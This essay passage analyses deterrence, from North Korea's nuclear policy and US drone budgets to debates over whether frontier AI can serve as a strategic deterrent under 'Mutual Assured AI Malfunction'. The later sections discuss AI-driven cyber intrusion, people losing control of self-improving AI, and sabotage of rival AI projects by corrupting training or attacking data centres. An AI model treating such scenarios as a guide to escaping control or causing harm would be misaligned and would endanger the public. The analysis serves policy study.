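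The day after the treaty expired, the Kremlin said that Russia and the United States both saw a need to start talks soon (Los Angeles Times, *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed*, 2026). Six months later, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) that there was no dialogue at all. On 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. They repeated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised talks on reducing nuclear risks (Kang, *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*). They announced no weapons limits and set no deadline for negotiating any (Hilotin, *'No winners in nuclear war'*, 2026).

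### North Korea's promise of cheaper defence

North Korea has more than a million soldiers, but many of its tanks and aircraft date from the Cold War. South Korea's economy is dozens of times larger, and the United States has promised to defend it. North Korea could not win a conventional arms race against both countries.

In March 2013, a few weeks after its third nuclear test, North Korea adopted *byungjin*, or parallel development, a policy of building nuclear weapons and the economy together. Kim Jong Un told his party that the policy's great advantage was that it would strengthen the country's defences without a larger defence budget, leaving more for the economy and living standards. Eisenhower and Khrushchev had made similar promises, but both also cut their armies.

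Kim Jong Un did not cut North Korea's armed forces, which South Korea's defence ministry estimated at 1.19 million people in 2012 and 1.28 million in 2022. North Korea's published budgets kept defence at about 16 per cent of state spending throughout those years. That would fit his promise to hold down defence spending if the figures were reliable, but few outsiders trust them. He did put off replacing old conventional weapons.

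The nuclear programme also cost North Korea export revenue. After further nuclear and missile tests, the UN Security Council banned most of the country's main exports in 2016 and 2017, including coal, textiles and seafood. By South Korean estimates, exports fell by more than 80 per cent in 2018. Kim declared that year that the parallel policy had succeeded and that the country would concentrate on the economy. After his talks with Trump failed in 2019, he returned to expanding the arsenal.

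South Korea responded mainly with conventional weapons. It built missiles to destroy North Korean launchers before they fire, defences to intercept any missiles that are launched, and a force to attack the North's leaders in retaliation. The plan to strike first puts pressure on North Korea to fire early. In 2022 North Korea passed a law allowing nuclear use if an attack on its leadership or nuclear forces appeared imminent.

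North Korea has since resumed buying the conventional weapons it had put off. In September 2025 Kim watched tests of new tank armour and said that the next party congress would adopt a policy of building nuclear and conventional forces in parallel, according to Observador's *Nova política militar norte-coreana combinará armas nucleares e convencionais* (2025). The parallel policy of 2013 had instead combined nuclear weapons with economic development. By September 2025 North Korea had sent about 15,000 soldiers to support Russia's war in Ukraine. Its army gained experience of modern fighting, and Russia became a customer for its shells and missiles, so it may be able to afford both forces more easily than in 2013.

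At the congress in February 2026, Kim promised more nuclear weapons and more ways to deliver them, along with drones and attack systems that use AI, according to The Japan News' *North Korea’s Kim Promises More Nuclear Weapons* (2026). In June he told party leaders to speed up work on a 10,000-ton missile cruiser and "powerful conventional weapons", fortify the southern border and build new naval bases, according to Xinhua's *Top DPRK leader vows to beef up national defense at key meeting* (2026). He cited South Korea's plan for nuclear-powered submarines as part of the threat. In July the party's military commission approved measures to enlarge and improve the nuclear force, and Kim called for modernising the rest of the military, according to AsiaOne's *North Korea decides on measures to expand nuclear forces, KCNA reports* (2026).

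## Military AI in place of troops and costly weapons

In November 2014 Chuck Hagel, the American defence secretary, announced a programme to develop robots, autonomous systems and other new technology. According to The Columbian's *Hagel US military in need of innovation*, he compared it with the New Look and with the Pentagon's work on stealth aircraft and precision weapons in the 1970s. Officials came to call the three efforts offset strategies because each used a technological lead to make up for an opponent's advantage, which was originally its larger forces.

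In a January 2015 speech, *The Third U.S. Offset Strategy and its Implications for Partners and Allies*, Deputy Defence Secretary Robert Work described the first offset as a way to avoid paying for 92 Western divisions against the old estimate of 175 Soviet ones. He credited the New Look with reducing manpower and keeping spending below earlier projections. Robert Martinage, a defence analyst and former Navy official, was more careful. The journalist Peter Grier quotes him as calling nuclear weapons a cost-effective "backstop" for outnumbered conventional forces, "not a wholesale replacement for them".

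The second offset was meant to replace nuclear weapons. By the 1970s the Soviet arsenal had made NATO's nuclear threats hard to believe, so the Pentagon looked for a conventional way to stop the waves of Soviet tanks that would follow a first attack. Its Assault Breaker project combined airborne sensors with missiles that scattered small anti-tank weapons over a wide area. According to Work, the head of the Soviet General Staff concluded after a successful test in 1982 that such weapons could do as much damage as tactical nuclear ones. The new weapons did not shrink the American armed forces, which grew from about 2.05 million people in 1980 to 2.17 million in 1987. The large cuts came after the Cold War ended.

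It is harder to say what the third offset was supposed to replace. Work worried that China and Russia had studied American methods and built missiles, cyber weapons and electronic defences to counter them. He wanted to restore an eroding lead, and did not promise a smaller army. Brookings' *Technology and the Third Offset foster innovation* lists his five priorities as learning machines, human–machine collaboration, equipment that assists soldiers, combat teams of crewed and uncrewed vehicles, and better autonomous weapons. Most of these involve machines working with people rather than replacing them.

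The third offset also does not threaten devastation. Nuclear weapons deter by threatening punishment, whereas autonomous weapons mostly deter by denial. The earlier condition for deterrence was *rN* > *G*. A drone defence imposes a much smaller loss, *N*, than a nuclear strike, but it raises the chance of a reply, *r*, because a government can shoot at a raiding party without risking its own cities. Autonomous weapons can therefore deter small attacks that the threat of massive retaliation could not.

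The disadvantage of AI-guided drones is that they have to win battles, whereas a few nuclear warheads can deter for decades without anyone firing them. An army at war uses up drones by the thousand and needs a factory to replace them. An opponent can also jam them, shoot them down or build more of its own.

### What the United States has bought and cut

The Pentagon started its Replicator programme in 2023 to field thousands of drones cheap enough to lose. It asked for $500 million for the programme in fiscal 2025, according to Task & Purpose's *Pentagon's drone strategy calls for putting $54 billion DAWG in the fight*. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) then absorbed Replicator. DAWG received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026. The Trump administration asked for $54.6 billion for DAWG in 2027, almost as much as the $57.2 billion it wanted for the entire Marine Corps.

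That increase, to about 240 times the earlier figure, exaggerates the change because the new request combines spending on unmanned systems from across the department. *Trump's FY27 Budget Proposal Includes $1.5T for Pentagon* (Edwards, 2026) gives a fairer measure. All spending on drones and defences against them would triple to more than $74 billion, while the whole defence request rose by 42 per cent to $1.5 trillion. On these figures, this spending accounts for about $50 billion of the increase and everything else for nearly $400 billion. A government replacing its older forces with drones would not ask for so much more money for those older forces.

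Most of the DAWG money would not buy drones either. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, breaks down the main part of the request:

| Fiscal 2027 request | $ billion |
|---|---:|
| Buying unmanned systems | 16.9 |
| Defences against unmanned systems | 14.4 |
| Supplying forces under attack | 13.5 |
| Software and systems for drones that work together | 4.5 |
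| Personnel and institutions | 4.3 |
| Total | 53.6 |

The administration put this $53.6 billion, along with $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, into a separate $350 billion package that the Senate could pass by a simple majority. The ordinary budget included only $1 billion for DAWG. In early December 2026 the White House budget director, Russell Vought, acknowledged that the package probably would not pass, according to Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path*. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that Senate appropriators had meanwhile proposed $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone weapons, including an extra $3 billion for DAWG.

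The plainest official statement of substitution came in June 2026, when Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that without the reconciliation package the department would have to ask how many "exquisite weapons" it was willing to sacrifice for cheap autonomous ones (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon may 'sacrifice' traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*, 2026). He was warning about what might happen, whereas the Senate bill adds money for drones as well as for ships, munitions and new aircraft. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* describes the bill's total as the largest annual discretionary investment in defence in American history, after inflation.

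The United States has replaced some military units and weapons with drones. In February 2024 the Army cancelled a new scout helicopter after spending about $2 billion on it. Its leaders said drones and satellites could now do much of the scouting more cheaply. In April 2025 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered the Army to reduce its crewed attack-helicopter units and add swarms of drones. That July he gave the services 60 days to identify other programmes that drones could replace more cheaply or more effectively, according to Defence Blog's *Pentagon orders rapid drone build-up*.

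The Marine Corps went further. From 2020 it gave up all its tanks and most of its cannon artillery, and planned to cut about 12,000 people, to pay for missiles, drones and other equipment for a war with China. AI was a small part of this, since the missiles mattered more. The plan most resembled the New Look in that the Marines prepared for one kind of war and accepted being weaker in others.

The Army also announced in 2024 that it would remove about 24,000 posts, but not because of AI. Most were already empty after years of poor recruiting, and many belonged to units it had built for counterinsurgency in Iraq and Afghanistan. Since then it has mostly added drones to existing units. By November 2026 it had delivered nearly 1,500 "launched effects", small drones that troops, vehicles or other aircraft can launch, to 11 divisions and three special task forces (Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*).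 The Air Force is likewise developing uncrewed aircraft to fly beside crewed fighters, while continuing with the crewed F-47 and B-21.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, a new four-star headquarters for drones and robots. He called the effort to create it Project Agincourt, after the 1415 battle in which English archers defeated a larger French army in heavy armour. In his memo he argued that cheap, precise weapons made in huge numbers now threaten the costly aircraft, ships and vehicles the American military relies on (Military Times, *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare*, 2026).

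A second memo, dated 30 November, sets the timetable. The project's leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, want the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027 and intend to send President Trump a nominee for commander by 7 January. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, quotes the command's mission, which includes "winning the cost exchange". She also points out that when Hegseth told the story of Agincourt, he left out that France went on to win the war.

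The cost exchange compares what each side spends to destroy the other's equipment. Lieutenant General Steven Marks, who runs DAWG, complained that an opponent can attack a $2 billion ship with a $100,000 drone (Breaking Defense, *‘Truly concerns me’: DAWG director warns funding lapse could kill ‘momentum’*, 2026). The ship costs as much as 20,000 of these drones, so an attacker who sinks it with fewer spends less than the defender loses.

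This is a good reason to worry about the ship, but it doesn't show that the United States can do without it. A navy also uses large ships to carry aircraft, escort convoys and stay at sea for months, and a $100,000 drone does none of these things. As with warheads and troops, a cheaper weapon saves money only to the extent that it does the same job. *Pentagon Pursues ‘High-Low’ Approach to Drone Procurement* (Klare, 2025) found that the department was buying both masses of disposable drones and a smaller number of expensive unmanned craft, which suggests that cheap drones cannot fully replace even expensive drones.

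The new command would not cut troops or platforms by itself. West's office can recommend moving money between programmes, but the services will still do most of the buying, according to The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The president can create the command under existing law, though the special budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants may need an act of Congress. A Senate committee has proposed a similar robotics command with weaker purchasing powers, but support in the House looks doubtful.

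The Army's response is mostly to add people. Its acting secretary ordered planners to work out how to fit autonomous systems into at least six existing types of unit, including armour and artillery, and to add drone and robotics specialists wherever they apply. Drone operators are still soldiers, so replacing troops in large numbers would require either operators who each control many drones or drones that need no operator. Pentagon programmes are working on letting one operator control many drones, but Fox News' *Pentagon jumps from $225M to $55B on drones* describes fully autonomous coordination at scale as still a technical challenge, particularly where an enemy can disrupt communications.

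### Ukraine, China and Europe

Ukraine has gone furthest in using drones to make up for shortages of shells and soldiers. When American aid stalled in the winter of 2023–24, Ukrainian gunners had to ration shells, and drone crews took over part of their work. An article from the Hoover Institution attributes 70 to 80 per cent of front-line casualties to drones and says that Ukraine spends roughly 30 per cent of its defence budget on them. Benjamin Jensen of CSIS told Task & Purpose that a drone can also defend a position in place of a soldier, which saves lives and lets an army cover more ground.

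This meets the aim of offsetting a stronger army, whether or not it saves money. Ukraine did not cut its troops, however. In April 2024 it lowered the minimum conscription age from 27 to 25, which suggests that drones had not solved its shortage of soldiers. AI was not responsible for most of the effect either, because people have flown most of the drones by remote control. The drones replaced soldiers and shells that Ukraine could not get, and nobody can say how large an army it would have needed without them.

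In 2015 Xi Jinping announced that China would cut its armed forces by 300,000 people, to about two million. Chinese strategists were beginning to write about "intelligentised" warfare, in which AI would play a central part, but the cuts were part of a wider reorganisation that moved resources from an oversized army to the navy, air force and missile forces. China has since kept building warships and combat aircraft while developing drones, so its AI programmes have added to a large conventional build-up instead of replacing it.

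Britain is the best European example of substitution. In 2021 the defence secretary, Ben Wallace, announced that the army would shrink from 76,500 trained soldiers to 72,500 by 2025, and argued that better technology would let fewer people achieve more. Money and weak recruiting mattered at least as much, since the army had been below its official size for years. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine the next year made the decision look worse. In its June 2025 defence review, Britain planned for crewed vehicles and aircraft to provide only a fifth of the army's striking power, and for reusable drones and expendable weapons to provide the rest. But the reviewers recommended slightly increasing the number of regular soldiers when money allowed.

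Germany is buying drones too, and plans to enlarge its armed forces from about 180,000 to 260,000 active personnel by 2035. Poland is also seeking a much larger army. The two governments expect to need both machines and troops against Russia.

### Why drones are easier to copy than warheads

A new nuclear state needs reactors or enrichment plants, which other governments can often detect. A simple attack drone needs an engine, an airframe, explosives and electronics, and a state can buy many of these commercially. The Japan Times' *Hagel announces push to boost U.S. military's technological edge* (2014) reported that Hagel admitted the Pentagon did not dominate the technologies it hoped to exploit. This is a serious weakness in an offset strategy. Work said American planners chose precision weapons for the second offset because they knew the Soviet Union "could not duplicate" them.

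The United States and Russia, two of the world's largest military powers, have both adopted drone designs from Iran, a country under heavy sanctions. Russia uses Iranian-designed drones in Ukraine. The American LUCAS attack drone is a copy of the Iranian Shahed, and US forces first used it in combat in March 2026, against Iran, according to Verkkouutiset's *USA näyttää perustavan uuden puolustushaaran*.

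Cheap production may also favour America's rivals. At a Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) hearing in March, a speaker said American drones cost 5 to 25 times as much as Chinese ones. If the United States spent its requested $16.9 billion on drones at $100,000 each, it could buy 169,000. A rival paying a fifth of the price could buy as many for $3.4 billion, and one paying a twenty-fifth could do so for less than $700 million. The gap is probably smaller for complex military drones, but the United States may not have the advantage it had in 1953, when it led in both the number of warheads and the capacity to make more.

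Suppose a new weapon costs *K* to develop and buy, and lets a government save *s* a year on other forces until its rivals copy it after *T* years. The saving then ends, and the government has to spend *d* a year on defences against the copies. Over *H* years, it gains:

*sT* − *K* − *d*(*H* − *T*)

In an invented example, *K* is $20 billion, *s* is $10 billion, *d* is $5 billion and *H* is ten years. The government saves $50 billion if rivals need eight years to copy the weapon, but loses $25 billion if they need three. It breaks even if they need a little under five years.

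The formula suits a country that introduces a weapon. The United States introduced the atomic bomb, but it did not introduce cheap attack drones. Iran and Russia already have them, so the United States has to pay for defences whether or not it buys its own. It requested $14.4 billion for those defences, nearly as much as it requested for buying unmanned systems. The United States may still be right to buy the drones because falling behind could cost more, but that is an argument for higher spending.

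In an October 2026 letter to companies, West and Strasiser said the goal was a military that adapts faster than its opponents, "not a particular drone" (quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*). That could preserve a lead even if rivals copied every model within a year. It would also mean paying for new models every year, which is hard to reconcile with Hegseth's description of the drone money as a one-time investment. The Senate Appropriations Committee thinks progress on drones, as on munitions and shipbuilding, will require steady increases in funding.

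## Whether states treat frontier AI as a strategic deterrent

Some strategists expect frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, to give a more lasting advantage than drones, which rivals can copy quickly. They are thinking of two future kinds of system, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most intellectual work as well as skilled people, and superintelligence, which would do it far better than anyone. Some writers compare being first to build such a system with having the only nuclear arsenal.

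People who compare frontier AI to a nuclear deterrent may mean different things. They may mean that a state with the best AI could threaten unacceptable harm, for instance by shutting down an opponent's power grid. They may mean that a large lead in AI would make a state so dominant that rivals would give way without a fight. Or they may mean that governments would deter each other from building the most powerful AI by threatening to sabotage the attempt, in which case the deterrent is the threat of sabotage rather than the AI.

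### Threatening harm with the best AI

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from wide release because it could carry out cyberattacks. According to Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, General Joshua Rudd, head of the National Security Agency and Cyber Command, confirmed that the model got into nearly all of "our classified systems" within hours. The claim is second-hand and comes from an essay arguing for a ban, but if it is right, frontier models are already serious weapons.

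A powerful weapon is not necessarily a good deterrent. A government can test a nuclear bomb in public without making the next one less useful, but if it demonstrates a way into an opponent's power grid, the opponent will fix the vulnerability. The opponent therefore has to guess at *N*, the harm it would suffer, in the earlier condition for deterrence, *rN* > *G*.

A nuclear-armed opponent may also respond to a cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that the United States declared in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. A state that threatened a crippling cyberattack would run some of the same risks as one that threatened a nuclear attack, and would be less confident that its attack would work. Neither the American nor the Chinese government appears to have publicly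 threatened to answer an invasion with a crippling cyberattack.

### Whether a lead would bring dominance

The argument that AI could make one state dominant depends on AI that improves AI. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) uses the term "intelligence recursion" for AI research that needs no human researchers. Hendrycks and Khoja think a state that started such a recursion could pull far ahead of its rivals, then develop new weapons faster than anyone could respond.

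The size of a leader's advantage depends on the speed of progress as much as on the length of the lead. If some measure of capability doubles every *d* months, a leader who is *g* months ahead is 2<sup>*g*/*d*</sup> times as capable by that measure. A three-month lead therefore makes the leader 19 per cent more capable if capability doubles every year, and eight times as capable if it doubles every month.

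Even an eightfold lead in AI might not make a nuclear-armed rival submit. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) argues that the winner of the AI race will not rule the world unless its AI can disable other countries' nuclear weapons. If it can't, the leader might still win most proxy wars, because no country would start a nuclear war over one. If China led, for example, the United States might be unable to stop Chinese expansion in the South China Sea but could still deter an invasion of its own territory. This is the stability–instability paradox, with the advantage coming from AI instead of stronger conventional forces.

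The early nuclear age gives their caution some support. Only the United States had atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, yet the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948. But the American arsenal was small, and supporters of the dominance argument expect superintelligence to do much more than a few dozen bombs could.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites other reasons for doubt. The political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures to protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence, and other scholars think spies would soon steal any advantage. Governments may still act out of fear of such an advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) warns that a rival might risk nuclear war to prevent American dominance, even while deeply uncertain whether such dominance is technically possible.

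### How Mutual Assured AI Malfunction is supposed to work

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They predicted a standoff that they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), and advised governments on how to keep it stable. Their argument has five steps:

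1. A state that alone had superintelligence might develop weapons that its rivals could not resist. The rivals could not rely on a promise that it would use them peacefully.
2. The most likely route to superintelligence is an intelligence recursion. People might lose control of the result, so even the leader's allies would have reason to fear the attempt.
3. The project would need huge data centres that are hard to hide, and AI companies protect their secrets badly. Rivals could therefore find out what was happening.
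4. Rivals could disrupt the project. They might begin by secretly spoiling the training of a model, move on to open cyberattacks, then bomb data centres, and finally threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.
5. Each government would foresee this and hold back. The threat of sabotage would also help governments to demand inspections of each other's projects.

TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* extends the argument to Russia, which has little chance of building superintelligence first and so has a strong reason to stop others from doing so.

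The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, in which each side deters a nuclear attack by being able to retaliate. Under MAIM, a state attacks before its rival's AI project succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Most of the sabotage would be deterrence by denial, since it makes the project likely to fail. Attacks on other targets would be deterrence by punishment.

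When the prize is very large, denial has to be very reliable. Suppose a state values dominance at *V* and spends *K* on the project. Sabotage stops the project with probability *s*, and if it does, the rival adds a punishment *P*. If the sabotage fails, the state becomes too powerful to punish. It goes ahead if:

(1 − *s*)*V* − *K* − *sP* > 0

In an invented example where *V* is 1,000 and *K* is 100, sabotage alone deters the state only if it works at least 90 per cent of the time. If it works half the time, the rival must also threaten a punishment of at least 800, almost as large as the prize.

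This is close to the main objection in *Refining MAIM* (2025), an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to stop AI development at a much earlier stage. MIRI expects sabotage to delay a project without stopping it. To deter a determined state, a rival would have to threaten wider attacks, which are more likely to lead to war. Iskander Rehman and two colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, add that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys, so it may as well try.

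Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would be useful even against a state that continued its AI project. That state would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and might choose slower and safer methods. Ignoring repeated warnings would also reveal its intentions. These are real benefits, but they would only slow a race, which falls short of the "assured" malfunction in MAIM's name.

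### Detection, red lines and escalation

Jason Ross Arnold doubts that governments could tell how close a rival was to superintelligence, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). They can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may matter as much and can't be photographed. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, having spent much less than its American competitors, senior American officials admitted that it had surprised them.

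Arnold describes two possible mistakes. A government might see a rival buying chips for an ordinary cloud-computing service, interpret the purchase as a bid for dominance, and attack. Or it might miss a real bid and lose everything. Because the second mistake looks worse, a frightened government would lean towards attacking. The missile gap scare began with a similar overestimate of a rival, which satellites eventually corrected. Rendall and colleagues think that AI is harder to count than missiles or aircraft and that current tests of its abilities are imprecise.

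Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, which is why they recommend inspections. They are right about the danger, but MIRI argues that their remedy is circular. A government is supposed to get inspections by threatening to attack forbidden projects, but it needs inspections to tell which projects are forbidden.

It is also unclear what would justify an attack. Wildeford and Delaney contrast a nuclear launch, which nobody could mistake for normal activity, with AI research, which advances in small steps. If no single step is worth a war, a state can keep advancing one step at a time. Kaufmann raised the same problem with massive retaliation in the 1950s.

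Hendrycks proposed the start of an intelligence recursion as the red line. MIRI objects that this is about the last point at which a rival could react. Another critic, David Abecassis, thinks a recursion might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years, and that a vague line can still deter. They note that no rival has tested exactly how destructive a cyberattack on American infrastructure would have to be to provoke a nuclear reply. But a state close to superintelligence would have far more reason to test the line, because it might expect to dominate the world, while an attacker would gain little by destroying a power grid.

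Rendall and colleagues think the self-reinforcing process has arguably begun, since AI programs already do much of the engineering behind new AI. If so, states are moving towards the proposed red line, and no government is publicly known to have sabotaged a rival's frontier model in response. The threat may still work at a later stage, but the absence of known sabotage is what one would expect if states could approach the line gradually without provoking an attack.

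Sabotage is harder when a project is spread over many sites. Wildeford and Delaney expect developers to be able to train models across several sites, move work after an attack, or build underground. MIRI adds that a developer who discovers interference can go back to a saved copy of the model. It cites Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges but probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In the war games that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese players usually sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both projects but did not stop them. Such games are weak evidence about real governments, but they show that people who accept the logic of sabotage may still keep racing.

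Hendrycks and Khoja think the largest data centres produce too much heat to put underground easily, and that protecting them would take time and money away from research. They also want governments to avoid hardening their projects in ways that would alarm a rival. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists data centres' energy supply among the targets. For the next few years physical attacks would probably do serious damage, but the cheaper and quieter methods are the easiest for a developer to defend against. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn that if projects became resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, and the standoff would be dangerously unstable.

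A missile strike on an American data centre would be an attack on a nuclear power's territory. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that Chinese leaders might rather risk American dominance than nuclear war. The RAND critics call the threat of such a strike "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja regard it as self-defence, because pursuing total dominance could itself count as an act of war. They expect other governments to agree as they come to understand the stakes. For now, as Wildeford and Delaney observe, most people consider training a model legitimate and bombing a data centre outrageous. A government would struggle to convince an opponent that it would start a war over something so widely accepted.

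### A race without a second strike

*The Nuclear Fallacy* (January 2026), an article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, rejects the idea that AI can serve as a deterrent. It argues that nuclear deterrence held during the Cold War because enough weapons would survive any surprise attack to destroy the attacker, whereas the winner of a race to AGI could lock its rival out of the rival's own networks, leaving it unable to retaliate. Both governments might deploy the technology knowing it was unsafe, because each feared coming second, a situation the article calls a "suicide region".

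Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, develops the same idea mathematically. A much simpler version shows how it works. Suppose a state that deploys gains *G* but runs a probability *q* of a catastrophe costing it *D*. If it waits, its rival deploys with probability *ρ*. The state then faces the same risk of catastrophe and also loses *M* by being dominated. If neither side deploys, nothing changes. Deploying is better if:

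*G* − *qD* > −*ρ*(*qD* + *M*)

This is the same as:

*G* + *ρM* > (1 − *ρ*)*qD*

If the state is certain that its rival will deploy, *ρ* is 1 and the right-hand side is zero. The size of the catastrophe then does not affect the decision, because the state will face it either way. Tan calls this the "cancellation effect".

Doubt about whether the rival will deploy can quickly change the result. Let *G* be 10, *M* be 20 and *qD* be 100. A state that is sure its rival will deploy also deploys, because it expects to lose 90 by deploying and 120 by waiting. If it thinks the rival is equally likely to deploy or hold back, its expected loss from waiting falls to 60, so it waits. In this example, a state deploys only if it thinks the chance of its rival deploying is above 75 per cent.

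Other models reach more hopeful conclusions because they assume that each state has more hopeful beliefs about the other. Tan cites one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who found that mutual restraint can be stable when the expected cost of losing control exceeds the advantage of going first. This is the case where *ρ* is zero in the formula above. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also models two states that can each race or pause, and examines the costs at which pausing is in their own interest. The disagreement is therefore largely about what each government believes the other will do, and whether anything can change that belief. A credible sabotage threat would lower *ρ*, as would an agreement that each side could verify.

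The Lowy Institute's history is also too simple in saying that the Soviet Union knew in 1960 that American submarines and hardened silos would survive an attack. The first American missile submarine began patrolling only that November, and the United States had no missiles in hardened silos yet. Wohlstetter had warned two years earlier that most of the bomber force might not survive. A secure second-strike capability took the United States years and a great deal of money to build, so the lack of one for AI today does not prove that it is impossible.

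Two RAND papers draw on that experience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defences against an opponent's AI, instead of trying to win or slow the race. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes resilience and mutual restraint in place of threats of preventive war. If a government is confident that it could survive being second, *M* is smaller and the government has less reason to take risks.

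### How frontier AI differs from nuclear weapons

| | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Satellites can count silos, bombers and submarines in port | Satellites can see data centres but not what a model can do |
| Survivability | Submarines and hardened silos can survive an attack | Data centres are vulnerable, but copies of a model may survive elsewhere |
| Speed of copying | Four years from the first American test to the first Soviet one | China about six months behind the United States in 2025, by one estimate |
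| Control by the owner | Governments own the weapons, which stay where people put them | Companies own most of the models, and may lose control of more capable ones |
| Certainty of harm | A warhead that reaches a city will devastate it | The damage from a cyberattack is hard to predict |

A protected nuclear arsenal helped to keep the peace by making a surprise attack pointless, but a protected AI project would remove the vulnerability on which MAIM depends. Frelinger and Mueller want more resilience, while Hendrycks and his colleagues want projects to remain open to sabotage, so a government could not easily follow both recommendations.

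Limits on AI are also harder to verify than limits on missiles. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors enforced a 1987 treaty that banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the similar-looking SS-25. The inspectors told the two apart by measuring the neutrons coming from their warheads. No instrument can similarly measure whether an AI model is dangerous. Fujimoto and Benz also point out that negotiations are slow and AI changes quickly, so a treaty could be out of date before anyone signed it.

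By Wildeford and Delaney's six-month estimate, a lead in frontier AI lasts a small fraction of the time that the American nuclear monopoly did. They also think China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that Chinese developers increasingly promote open-weight models, which other people can download and modify without stealing them.

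A gap in months does not measure everything that would matter in a conflict. Companies may keep their strongest models to themselves, as Anthropic did with Mythos, and outsiders cannot easily compare those. Two countries' models may be close in general ability but further apart in how well they break into defended networks, and one country may have the chips to run many more copies. The estimate also describes past progress, so it cannot rule out a sudden leap if one developer automates its research first. Still, a government basing its defence on having the best AI would have to assume that rivals might soon have something nearly as good.

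Frontier AI also differs from nuclear weapons in who owns it. Eisenhower's government owned its bombs and decided when to build more, while today's American government mostly buys AI from companies that also sell it to the public. A president can restrict those companies or requisition their models, but planners cannot count a commercial model among the country's defences the way the Joint Chiefs counted warheads.

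### What governments say

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, the Trump administration called achieving "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. The plan mostly proposed removing regulations, building data centres and power supplies, selling American AI to allies and keeping advanced chips from rivals. It treated AI as a source of economic and military strength, but did not propose deterring attacks by threatening to use a frontier model.

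That November Trump signed an order launching the Genesis Mission and described it as "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The order required the Energy Department to combine its supercomputers and the government's scientific data in a system for training AI models and automating research, in order to speed up work in fields such as nuclear fusion, biotechnology and new materials. Its aims were broader and less warlike than those of a commission advising Congress on China, which a year earlier, as Rendall and colleagues recount, had recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

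Trump's language in 2026 was closer to the dominance claim. In September the heads of several AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, called for slower development. Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins" (Yeni Şafak, *Trump rejects AI slowdown, says 'whoever wins AI wins'*). He worried about losing the American edge over China and argued that winning would itself help with the risks (AsiaOne, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). At the United Nations on 22 September he rejected what he called a "globalist scheme to control AI" (Republic World, *‘Goodbye AI, Hello Super Intelligence’*). He also announced that the American government would call AI "super intelligence" in official documents from then on (Stan, *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*, 2026).

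After Chinese leader Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, Trump said China wanted to stop American progress. He said he would not combine the two countries' AI efforts, because a country in the lead does not give its rival access (Antena 3's *SUA și China nu vor colabora pentru dezvoltarea AI*). He then set up a task force under the director of national intelligence to keep the United States ahead, according to Mediafax's *Donald Trump, delir pe tema inteligenței artificiale*.

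Trump's position softened slightly in November. After meeting Xi again in Shenzhen, he said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, and his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they wanted people to stay involved in military decisions. The blogger jacquesthibs notes in *Trump on superintelligence* (2026) that China's short official record of the meeting adds little detail.

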